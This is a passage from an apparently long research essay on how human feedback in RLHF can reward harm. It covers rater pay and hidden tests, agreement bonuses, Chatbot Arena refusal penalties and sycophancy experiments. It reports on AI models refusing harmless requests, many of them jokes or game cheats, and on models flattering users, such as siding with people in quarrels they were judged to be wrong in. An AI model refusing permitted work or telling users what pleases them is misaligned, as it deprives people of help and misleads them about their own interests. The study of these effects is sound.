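The instructions also determine how separate the helpfulness and harmlessness labels are. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, gives a bare refusal a harmlessness score of 0, partly because it doesn't contribute helpfully to the conversation, and reserves scores of 2 and 3 for detailed, well-reasoned responses. This may be a good way to discourage lazy refusals, but it puts some helpfulness back into the harm score. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) uses an AI model as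 the judge and separates the two more strictly. The judge is told to ignore safety when scoring helpfulness, and can give a harmlessness score of 7 to 9 to an answer that is no use to anyone. Answer D would get 0 for harmlessness under the first paper's rules and a high score under the second's, so the labels can't be pooled without checking the rules behind them.

Some unacceptable answers also do fairly well on both the helpfulness and harmlessness scales. When the *Safe RLHF* team attacked its own model between rounds of training, one kind of successful attack produced replies that gave harmful information and then criticised it. *Safe RLHF* describes these replies as an intermediate state on the way to a model that is both more helpful and more harmless.

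### The rater as a contractor

Good instructions achieve little if raters lose money by following them. Most of Anthropic's comparisons came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays by the task, and Bai and colleagues note that this encouraged quicker conversations. They found it easier to get very high-quality work on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour. When Anthropic introduced slower models, the Mechanical Turk workers pointed out that they could complete fewer tasks an hour, and Anthropic raised the rate.

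Paid raters can have a strong incentive to skim. In a made-up example, a rater earns 40 cents per comparison and can skim one in a minute or judge it carefully in three. Skimming pays $24 an hour and careful judging pays $8, so each careful judgement costs the rater 80 cents in lost earnings. If one comparison in 20 is a hidden test, which skimmers fail 40% of the time and careful raters 5% of the time, judging a comparison carefully lowers the chance of failing a test by 0.05 × 0.35, or 1.75 percentage points. Careful judging would then pay better only if a failed test cost the rater more than $0.80/0.0175, or about $46, the pay for about 114 comparisons.

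A company can drop a rater from the project, and losing weeks of future work may well cost the rater more than a $46 fine, which no company could reasonably impose for one wrong click. This threat makes raters careful to match the answer key. If the key rewards helpfulness, a rater who spots a harm has a strong reason to ignore it.

The damage from skimming depends on which answers skimmers choose. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who either judges a pair carefully or tosses a coin. Coin-tossing can't create a preference for harm. If careful judgements favour the harmful answer 10% of the time and only 40% of judgements are careful, then 34% of recorded judgements favour the harmful answer (0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 50%), and training would still push the model away from harm.

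But people in a hurry may favour the longer, more complete-looking answer instead of choosing at random. If the answer they pick is the harmful one 80% of the time, the recorded share is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 80%, or 52%. With β at 0.1, as in the earlier examples, training would then raise the rate of the harmful answer from 10% to about 20%, even though the careful judgements were nine to one against it.

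*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that raters' inconsistencies in two datasets were systematic and leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't show that pay was the cause, because people can be inconsistent when they have no settled opinion as well as when they are rushing. But it suggests that auditors shouldn't expect bad ratings to cancel out.

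### Testing the hidden tests

Liu, Cai and colleagues tried out hidden test questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person judged which answer was safer in nine pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Two of the nine pairs were tests, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base payment. The tests looked like the other questions for 45 people, while for the other 45 the researchers added a sentence to each test saying which answer to select. The table shows accuracy on the seven questions that were not tests.

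| Kind of test | Passed both tests | Failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like the other questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Stated which answer to select | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The disguised tests separated careful raters from careless ones better, as expected, since anyone who reads the prompt can pass a test that reveals its own answer. But the gap between the two kinds of rater was only 4.1 points wider on the disguised tests, which with seven questions is about 0.3 of a question per person. The sample was also small, with 90 people divided into four groups. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether a bonus makes people more careful.

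One of the tests that gave away its answer shows how pay can produce approval of visible harm. The prompt asks how to use social media to make an ex feel bad. One answer advises against it, and the other suggests posting hurtful comments and drawing in the ex's friends. The general instruction was to choose the safer answer, but an added sentence promised the bonus for choosing the second. People who chose it to earn the bonus had read the prompt closely and probably knew what they were choosing. Their choice would appear in the data as an ordinary preference for the cruel answer.

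Disguised tests have a different weakness. The researchers picked theirs from pairs on which a reward model's confidence in its answer was above 99.99%. If the raters whose judgments trained that model all overlooked some kind of harm, the model could give the wrong answer with high confidence, and the test would penalise anyone who noticed the harm. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest having human experts filter the candidates, which would help if the experts didn't overlook the same kind of harm.

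Adding tests also improves results only slowly when a company pays a fixed bonus for passing, because a rater who knows the pass mark can relax until they are only just above it. Under the assumptions in *How Humans Help LLMs*, such a company falls short of what it could achieve if it saw the rater's effort directly, and with n tests the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 100 tests to 400 cuts it by a factor of about 2.3. If pay instead rises steadily with measured quality, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the same increase cuts it by a factor of 4. Both results are about getting raters to supply more of whatever the company measures, so if it measures helpfulness, better contracts will make raters more diligent in approving answers that are helpful but harmful.

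### Paying people to agree

When there is no answer key, a company can compare raters with one another, for example by paying a bonus when two people give the same judgement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes such "output-agreement" methods among the ways to elicit honest opinions when there is no truth to check them against. But a rater who thinks that most of the others are wrong would probably miss the bonus by answering honestly.

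Suppose 100 raters compare the poisoning advice with the suggestion to talk to the neighbour. Seventy prefer the poisoning advice, and 30 object to the harm. Each earns a bonus for matching one other rater chosen at random. An objector has a 29% chance of the bonus by answering honestly and a 71% chance by correctly guessing the majority view and voting with it. If all 30 objectors vote with the majority, all 100 recorded votes will favour the poisoning advice. An auditor would see perfect agreement, which is usually taken as a sign of good data.

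The error can then persist after the raters who made it have left. Raters who object and stay honest get low scores and may lose the work, and a company might use a pair of answers to test new recruits because the votes on it were unanimous. This argument is based on incentives rather than experiments, and it assumes that raters can guess what the others will say. That seems realistic when the instructions stress helpfulness and one answer is plainly more helpful.

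At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues had raters review each other's conversations and found that people who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. Harm is often a difficult topic, so a company that dismissed raters for low agreement could lose some of those it most needed. Anthropic eventually chose raters mainly for the quality of their writing. In a later check, their judgements matched those of Anthropic's own researchers only about 63% of the time.

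More sophisticated schemes, called peer prediction, score raters on how their answers correlate with other people's. They aim to make honesty each rater's best strategy as long as the others are honest too. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that the usual guarantee covers only a rater's average score. It may fail when pay doesn't rise in step with the score, as with a bonus for reaching a threshold, and they propose a mechanism that avoids this for yes-or-no judgements. These schemes still don't independently check whether an answer is harmful. If most raters honestly favour the longer answer, a rater who rejects it as dangerous will match the others less often and score poorly.

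### What outsiders cannot see

The papers on InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant date from 2022, and much of the public evidence about more recent commercial work comes from leaks and from the raters themselves. In *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, Casilli (2025) quotes a newspaper account of a woman who rated answers for Google's Gemini through a contractor, GlobalLogic. For each task, she saw a prompt and two responses, chose the response that best fitted guidelines most readers of the article will never see, and rated it for violations.

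Documents about Bard, the chatbot that preceded Gemini, suggest that raters had little chance to look for harm. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports that they sometimes had as little as three minutes per response. Under the guidelines, they were to rely on what they knew or a quick web search, and did not need to check facts rigorously. Raters who approved a harmful answer under those conditions may simply not have had time to notice the harm.

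Developers may sometimes not know what their raters have been told. Surge AI, which supplies contractors to train models including Claude, had its own safety guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and violence, according to Futurism, which describes a leaked version last updated in July 2024. Surge also reportedly drew up a list of websites for contractors to use or avoid. After the list leaked, Anthropic said it had played no part in creating it and hadn't known it existed, according to beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*.

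For most commercial feedback, then, an outsider can't tell whether raters were told to put helpfulness or harmlessness first when the two conflicted, whether the same person also labelled the harm, or what would have got a rater dismissed. A company's published principles for its models don't answer these questions, because raters work under more detailed rules and their own pay terms. An auditor inside the company should ask for the instructions and pay terms that applied to each batch of data, including any that a supplier added. If nobody kept them, the auditor can have new raters judge a sample of the same pairs, all paid by the hour, with half told to put helpfulness first and the other half harmlessness. If 70% of the first group and 25% of the second choose the harmful answer, the instructions account for the 45-point difference, and the original 70% would be very weak evidence of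 how much raters care about the people who get hurt.

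## When the harm falls on someone else

Users of a chatbot have no rating instructions to follow, so their choices should be better evidence of how much they care about other people. Suppose a user asks for a message that will humiliate an ex, gets a good one and approves. The user knows what the message is for, and little of the harm will fall on the user. The ex would presumably disapprove, but only the user gives feedback. In the approval rule, the obvious explanation for the user's approval is a low *a*, the weight a person gives to harm to others. Voters are in a similar position when an official's wrongdoing harms the public far more than it harms them.

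Researchers can learn about users like this one from how those users respond when a model declines a request. If these users give lower ratings to refusals of harmful requests, training on their ratings will teach the model to comply.

### The refusal penalty

The refusal penalty is how much less likely people are to prefer an answer if it declines the request. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, measured it on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two models, and pick the better one or declare a tie. The study covers 49,938 comparisons, each limited to a single prompt so that earlier exchanges could not affect the choice.

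Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier to find the refusals. The classifier was based on RoBERTa, a small language model often used to sort text. In an ethical refusal, the model declines for reasons such as safety, law or decency. In a technical refusal, it declines because it lacks the information or ability, for instance when someone asks for the current price of gold. In a disclaimer, it mentions a problem of either kind but attempts the task anyway. An answer that gave both kinds of reason counted as ethical, and one that declined but offered a legal alternative still counted as a refusal.

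| Kind of answer | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

The last column is the most useful because both answers in each pair respond to the same request and only one refuses. Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, even after adjusting for the models involved, the length of the answers and how closely they matched the prompt. The result therefore doesn't seem to be due to refusing models writing worse answers in general.

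The classifier agreed with 88% of the hand labels on answers it had not seen in training. Its mistakes probably make the penalty look too small. Normal answers outnumber ethical refusals by more than 30 to 1. If the classifier mistook even a few in a thousand normal answers for refusals, these errors would noticeably raise the refusals' apparent win rate.

Ethical refusals may do worse than technical ones because the people who receive them wanted something harmful. They may also do worse because they sound like accusations, and users can dislike being lectured even when they mean no harm. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classifies the wording of refusals and reports that Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, gave ethical grounds in 75% of its refusals, and in 83% when it reasoned before answering.

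Wording seems to matter. Pasch found that ethical refusals one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 points higher, while those one standard deviation more similar to the prompt had a win rate 1.6 points higher. Users may have liked the reasons or alternatives that longer refusals often contain, but the study measured only the length.

### Whether the refused requests were harmful

A refusal penalty would exist even if every user cared about strangers as much as themselves. When a request is harmless, the harm term in the approval rule is zero, so a refusal deprives the user of the gain *b* without preventing any harm. Someone who asks for help cheating at a video game and gets a moral lecture has good reason to vote for the other model.

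Many of the refusals on Chatbot Arena seem to have been of this kind. Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation filter, which detects categories such as violence, hate and illegal activity. The filter left 70% of the prompts that had drawn an ethical refusal unflagged. These often involved light-hearted jokes or cheating in games.

The overall penalty for ethical refusals is weak evidence that users reward harm, because so many of the requests appear harmless. Excluding ties, ethical refusals lost about 86% of comparisons, and roughly 73% of all these comparisons involved unflagged prompts. Users could have produced the 86% by voting against every refusal on the unflagged prompts and splitting evenly on the flagged ones.

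The results for flagged prompts are more informative. The last column of this table again leaves out ties.

| Prompt that drew the refusal | Refusals | Won | Lost | Tied | Lost, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 1,859 | 7% | 55% | 38% | 89% |
| Flagged for any reason | 796 | 11% | 43% | 45% | 80% |
| Flagged as illicit | 443 | 15% | 34% | 51% | 69% |
| Flagged as hate | 41 | 17% | 44% | 39% | 72% |
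| Flagged as violence | 234 | 5% | 57% | 38% | 92% |

Pasch concludes that users accept refusals more readily when the request is clearly inappropriate. That may be true, but these figures include pairs in which both models refused. Such a pair will often end in a tie, and if it doesn't, it adds one win and one loss. Both models are more likely to refuse when a request is plainly dangerous, so refusals of dangerous requests would look better even if users felt the same about refusals of every kind of request.

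The effect could be large. Suppose that, whatever the prompt, a refusal wins 4% and loses 70% of comparisons with a normal answer, and wins 10% and loses 10% of comparisons with another refusal. If the other model refuses a quarter of the unflagged prompts and half of the flagged ones, refusals will lose 55% of comparisons on unflagged prompts and 40% on flagged ones. That would explain all of the observed fall from 55% to 43%. But their win rate would rise only from 5.5% to 7%, less than the observed rise from 7% to 11%, so users may still be somewhat more tolerant of refusals when the request is flagged.

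Even on prompts flagged as illicit, refusals lost more than two-thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties. They would probably have lost a larger share if pairs in which both models refused were excluded. With β at 0.1, as in the earlier examples, a 69% preference for answering over refusing would be enough to take a model from answering 10% of such prompts to answering nearly all of them.

This is decent evidence that users' votes reward answering requests that a filter classes as illegal, but much weaker evidence that users don't care who gets hurt. A novelist may ask how burglars pick locks, and someone who asks where to buy drugs is mainly risking their own health. The winning answer may also have been useful without being dangerous. Since people visit Chatbot Arena to compare models, some probably type in an alarming request to see what happens. They have no victim in mind, so their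 votes are no evidence about *a*.

Votes from curious visitors still count in training, and a model that learns from those votes to give working instructions for a poison will also give them to someone who wants to poison a person.

### People asked to play the villain

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether users' motives matter by assigning them. The 480 participants, all recruited in the United States, each put eight prepared questions to chatbots and rated the replies on seven-point scales, giving 3,840 ratings. Half of each person's questions came with an innocent motive and half with a malicious one. For example, a participant might ask which documents prove someone's identity, either as a notary preparing for a signing or as a would-be identity thief.

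GPT-4o had written five kinds of reply to each question: a full answer, a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a refusal with an offer of safer information, and vague general information with no mention that anything was withheld. The researchers call the last kind partial compliance. The table shows the average ratings, calculated from the paper's regression results.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Ethical appropriateness |
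|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.96 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.41 | 5.34 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.51 |
| Refusal with safer information | 2.78 | 4.57 | 4.25 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 3.60 |

Compared with a full answer, a flat refusal raised frustration by 2.85 points and partial compliance raised it by 1.11, about 60% less. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend partial compliance as the best way to refuse.

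But partial compliance lowers frustration partly by hiding the refusal. Participants rated it as slightly more transparent than a refusal that included reasons, although the researchers had designed it to be evasive. An honest user who gets a vague reply may conclude that the model has no more information, and won't be told to look elsewhere, so lower frustration is a poor measure of how well the model served that user.

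The researchers also report that the participant's assigned motive explained almost none of the variation in ratings. Motive could still affect the refusal penalty, which depends on how people rate refusals relative to full answers, because that difference can change while average ratings stay the same. The result therefore doesn't establish that people are equally pleased to get help whether they mean well or badly.

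Adding up the paper's published coefficients gives the difference between ratings of a full answer and a flat refusal for each motive. With an innocent motive, participants rated their satisfaction with a full answer 3.94 points higher than with a refusal. With a malicious motive, the gap was 2.95 points, about a quarter smaller. The gap in ratings of ethical appropriateness fell by nearly half, from 3.05 points to 1.66. Even participants playing someone with a malicious motive still preferred the full answer and rated it as more ethical.

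Zheng and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same regression, that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals. They rely on individual coefficients, which can't support this conclusion. The regression includes a term for whether the reply suited the motive, but the motive and the reply completely determine that term, so the separate coefficients have no unique values. The coefficients do add up to a unique total for each combination of motive and reply, and the gaps above use those totals.

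This experiment could not have hurt anyone, because the researchers screened every reply for harmful content and the questions were as mild as "How do vaccines work?" They also could not confirm that participants stayed in character. The ratings measure how people feel about a chatbot that gives harmless information to an imaginary villain, and real users who want to injure someone might feel differently.

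Zheng and colleagues then scored the five kinds of reply with five reward models and with GPT-4o acting as a judge. When the context included a malicious motive, several of the six ranked the flat refusal first, although people liked it least. But on a separate set of questions that looked openly harmful, two reward models ranked full answers first regardless of motive. Replacing human feedback with AI feedback may therefore remove the penalty for refusing or preserve it, depending on which model scores the replies.

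### Users who leave

A user who dislikes a refusal may also give up on the conversation. Chatbots' replies are partly random, so the same model can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. *RAW* ("Refusal Aversion in the Wild"; Kireyev, 2026) uses this variation to estimate how often users give up after a refusal. In one set of logs, ten conversations began with the same request for a cartoon synopsis in which a character hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. GPT-4 Turbo refused nine times and complied once.

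Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer to a similar prompt, adjusting for the prompt's content and its score on a moderation filter. Thirteen combinations of model and dataset had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

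The adjustment changed the results a lot for some models. Users of Koala-13b, an early open model, were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but after adjustment the estimated effect of the refusal itself was only about 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. People who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the model does, so an auditor who compares refused conversations with answered ones without adjusting for this could greatly overstate how much refusals drive users away.

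Continuing a conversation is also different from approving of it. Excluding blank messages, 58% of messages after a refusal repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried to trick or pressure the model into answering. Only 6.5% of messages after an answer used tricks or pressure. A user who argues with a refusal for ten minutes would look more engaged than one who accepts it and leaves.

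Kireyev comes closer than the Chatbot Arena study to isolating the effect of a refusal, but provides less evidence about harm. Its threshold for a "risky" prompt was low enough to include an exam question about the facial nerve, and the cartoon synopsis poses no threat to anyone. The results are best read as the penalty for refusing in general, on two research platforms whose users include many enthusiasts and testers.

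### Competition over how much to refuse

If refusals drive some users away, developers have a commercial reason to make their models refuse less. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) study this using votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They fit a discrete choice model, which gives each option a value and predicts how often people will choose it (the Bradley–Terry model is a simple two-option example). Their model covers whether users make safe or risky requests and which language model they think gives the best response, allowing for the chance that it will refuse.

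They find that proprietary models give better responses and have larger market shares than open-source models, but refuse more often. These refusals let weaker open-source models compete for risky requests.

Suppose a proprietary model's answers are worth 10 to the user, an open-source model's answers are worth 7, and a refusal is worth nothing. Both models answer every safe request, but the proprietary model refuses half of risky requests and the open-source model refuses a tenth. The user gets more value from the proprietary model on safe requests (10 versus 7) but more from the open-source model on risky ones (an average of 6.3 versus 5). If a regulator made both models refuse 30% of risky requests, the user would get more from the proprietary model on those too (an average of 7 versus 4.9).

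Kireyev and Vitorino warn that mandatory uniform moderation could increase market concentration in favour of proprietary developers. Anyone setting such a rule would have to weigh that risk against the harm the rule prevents. The size of the effect is uncertain, because voting on LMArena is free, while people who pay for a chatbot also care about its price, its other features and whether their employer allows it.

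Competition also affects what auditors find. If people with risky requests move to the most permissive developer, its feedback will contain more approvals of harmful answers, and the strict developer's will contain fewer. The difference would come from users moving, but an auditor might attribute it to the strict developer having more considerate users or better raters. If the strict developer started refusing less, some of those users would come back, so it could not assume that approvals of harmful answers would stay rare in its feedback.

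### Measuring concern for other people

To find out whether users reward harm to others, researchers would need to repeat the comparison of refusals and answers using only requests that really are harmful. People who haven't seen the votes should judge whether a useful answer to each request would injure someone other than the user, and check that the answer shown would do so. Each pair should contain one harmful answer and one harmless one. Users should also read a plain statement of who would be hurt and how badly, so that they can't approve just because they missed the harm.

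The choice of harmless answer matters as much as the choice of request. If the harmless answer is always a flat refusal, users may vote for the harmful one only because they wanted some kind of help. Researchers should therefore also pair the harmful answer with one that is safe and useful, such as the earlier suggestion that, instead of poisoning the tree, the user ask the neighbour to prune it. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

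| Alternative to the harmful answer | Harm stated? | Prefer the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | No | 80% |
| Flat refusal | Yes | 65% |
| Safe and useful answer | Yes | 30% |

In this example, stating the harm changes the minds of 15% of users, and offering a useful alternative changes the minds of another 35%. Training on the first two rows would push a model towards harm and training on the last would push it away, even though the users and their values are the same in all three. A developer who saw only the first row would judge its users far too harshly, and one who saw only the last might not realise what its model would learn from comparisons with flat refusals.

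Researchers could also estimate *a* itself by changing the victim and the size of the harm. Suppose an AI offers users a shortcut that saves them an hour but causes an immediate financial loss. When the loss falls on the users themselves, half of them reject the shortcut once it reaches $10. When it falls on a stranger, half reject it only at $200. For the typical user, both losses exactly cancel the same gain, so

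1 × 10 = *a* × 200

and *a* is 0.05. This assumes that users notice the loss, believe in it and feel no loyalty to either side, but it doesn't require anyone to know how much the hour is worth to them.

Experiments like this can ethically use only minor harms. To study serious ones, a developer could apply the method in *RAW* to conversations it already holds. It would match near-identical harmful requests that its model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, then compare users' ratings. Independent judges would still have to confirm that the answers were harmful to others. Unlike role-playing participants, these users would have wanted what they asked for, and nobody would have to give out a dangerous answer for the research.

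## When the harm falls on the user who approves

Even users who care very little about strangers should reject answers that hurt them personally. When the user is the only victim, *a* drops out of the approval rule, and without any group loyalty the user approves if

b > v × d × harm to self

People often approve of sycophantic advice that seems to be bad for them. The pleasure of hearing that they are right is immediate, while any harm comes later, if at all. Someone who notices the harm and cares as much about next year as about today should turn down any answer that does them more harm than good.

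Suppose a man skips his sister's birthday dinner to watch a football match, then asks a chatbot whether she is overreacting. A reply that takes his side gives him relief worth 3 units. It also makes him less likely to apologise, which in one case out of five leads to a rift that does him 20 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.2 × 20, or 4 units, so on average the reply does him more harm than good. But if he gives later harm half weight, he counts it as only 2 units and approves of the reply, even if he has thought about the risk.

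He presses the thumbs-up while he still feels relieved. Asking him later would only partly help, because the harm is uncertain as well as delayed. If 100 people in his position rated the reply a year later, the 80 who had avoided a rift would probably still approve. The positivity rate would then be 80%, even though the group had gained 300 units of relief and lost 400 units to rifts.

### The appeal of agreement

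Raters favored agreement in early preference data. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness data Anthropic had collected for its first assistant. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, then fitted a model to predict the rater's choice from those features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices not used to fit it, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data.

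A match with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer the rater chose. The raters had written the prompts themselves, so the beliefs were presumably often their own.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but strong optimisation can amplify an effect of that size. If people prefer the agreeing answer 56% of the time and β is 0.1, as in the earlier examples, training raises how often the model gives that answer from 10% to about 55%. But the same raters also rewarded truthfulness, so an answer that matched a false belief would be rewarded for agreeing but penalised for being false. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

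More recent experiments concern personal advice, where there is often no fact to check. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than humans, which seems to mean 49 percentage points. On general requests for advice, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models averaged 48 points higher, about 87%.

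These rates leave out replies that took no explicit side. On the general requests, the typical model took a side in only 885 of 3,027 cases, so the 87% doesn't describe most of its advice. The researchers also tested 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had decided they did. When required to give a verdict, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

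Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel in which the Reddit forum had judged them in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own for eight turns with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

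Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released an earlier version of the paper under the same title. It covers two of these experiments, with 1,604 people, and reports how participants rated the advice. The table shows the average answer of people who received sycophantic advice minus that of the others. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the rest from 1 to 7. The researchers wrote the replies about imagined quarrels in both a neutral and a friendly style, and the figures in that column appear to be for the neutral one.

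| Outcome | Imagined quarrel | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the AI's performance | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

Participants who discussed their own conflicts rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher for quality. The same replies made them 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

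Each of these participants used only one version of the AI. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people described a personal situation and had a short conversation about it with each of three chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, without being told which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one.

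A 54.6% share is a stronger preference among three options than it would be between two. It amounts to 273 people, and the reported chi-squared statistic implies that the other two chatbots got 125 and 102 votes. If removing one chatbot wouldn't change how people compare the remaining two, the sycophantic one would win about 69% of head-to-head choices against one rival and 73% against the other. That is about as strong as Chatbot Arena users' preference for answers over refusals on illicit prompts, and would affect training about as much.

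People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than people who chose a different one to say that their chosen chatbot had understood them best. They were not significantly more or less likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. This suggests that the sycophantic chatbot stood out by making people feel understood.

In a separate experiment with 391 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found the same pattern in ratings of support. Participants felt that the sycophantic chatbot gave more emotional support than a neutral one (d = 0.54) and did more for their self-esteem (d = 0.73), but they rated the two about equally on practical information (d = 0.07). The extra gain *b* from sycophancy was therefore mostly a feeling, and people have already had all of it when they rate the conversation.

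### What agreement costs

It is less clear how much this kind of advice hurts the people who like it. In the imagined quarrels, the Reddit verdict gives some reason to think an apology was due, but nobody had judged the real conflicts, which the researchers had deliberately kept ambiguous and fairly minor. Some participants were presumably in the right, and a chatbot instructed to call their behaviour unjustified may have persuaded them to apologise unnecessarily.

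Cheng and colleagues also didn't include a group that received no advice, so the experiments can't show which chatbot changed people's minds. In the real conflicts, participants' average belief that they were in the right was about 5.2 out of 7 after sycophantic advice and about 4.2 after critical advice. The sycophantic chatbot may have made people surer of themselves, the critical one may have made them doubt themselves, or both. A developer choosing between the two styles needs only the difference, but judging whether sycophantic advice is worse than none requires knowing what people believed before any advice.

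Ibrahim and colleagues used a milder comparison, a neutral chatbot whose replies were ordinary ones from which a language model had removed any validating language. In an experiment with 1,099 people discussing conflicts, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. The earlier experiments measured different outcomes, so these results don't contradict them. But they do make it more likely that some of the gap in those experiments came from the critical chatbot.

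The same researchers looked for harms that take longer to appear in a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Participants in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about things they were doing that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Compared with people who used the neutral chatbot, those who used the sycophantic one found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice. They also ended up less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 (d = 0.20), although they spent about as much time with other people as before.

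The researchers trace this dissatisfaction to participants comparing the chatbot with other people. Participants in the neutral group rated the people in their lives 0.56 points higher than the chatbot at understanding them, but in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points. Participants were also more willing to ask friends and family for advice than to ask the chatbot, and this gap was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group. A separate experiment found a hint of this after a single conversation, when people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand them (d = 0.18).

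These harms are small. An effect of 0.20 puts the average person in the sycophantic group at about the 42nd percentile of the neutral group, and the researchers had listed social satisfaction as an exploratory measure. They found no effect on mood over the three weeks or on intellectual humility. Relying on a chatbot almost as much as on friends may even be an improvement for someone whose friends give bad advice. Still, this study provides the best evidence of delayed harm among the five, because people approved of each conversation while something else in their lives got slightly worse.

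In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) did include people who received no advice, and found that a sycophantic chatbot could improve decisions. About 1,500 participants each completed 10 tasks from a set of 30, most of them for real money. The tasks included dividing $3 with a stranger, choosing investments and estimating a tax bill. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first spent about three minutes talking to a chatbot. The chatbot was either an ordinary one or one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

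The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measure, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. It still moved people away from that leaning. Without a conversation, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices about 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Of the 249 researchers surveyed for the study, 82% expected sycophantic advice to widen the gap.

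Moving towards the middle isn't always an improvement, but people's errors also fell by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot supplied information and arguments that people had neglected, and that this outweighed its bias. For example, someone who has thought only of reasons to send the stranger nothing may learn more from one reason to be generous than from three more reasons not to be.

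With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the user's leaning, and the gap between the two groups was about the same as with no conversation. The extra sycophancy therefore removed the chatbot's moderating effect but did not make choices more extreme than they would have been without a conversation.

Much of the apparent conflict with the experiments on quarrels arises because the studies make different comparisons. Advice can be better than no advice and still worse than franker advice. Conlon and Schwardmann found that ordering for accuracy, though the difference between their two chatbots was not always significant.

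The task probably matters too. A chatbot can use the tax rules to correct a user's mistake about a tax bill, but it has only the user's side of a quarrel, so even a fair answer can add less. Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic version was also less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view, which the user has often neglected.

The studies also measure different outcomes. One-off financial choices have little to do with pride, while a quarrel can threaten someone's belief that they are a decent person. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more damage in personal conflicts, and in politics, where loyalty to a side can make agreement more appealing. Their experiment also could not detect harm that builds up over weeks. It is good evidence against the claim that sycophantic advice generally distorts decisions, but little reassurance about the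 man and his sister.

### What people could see when they approved

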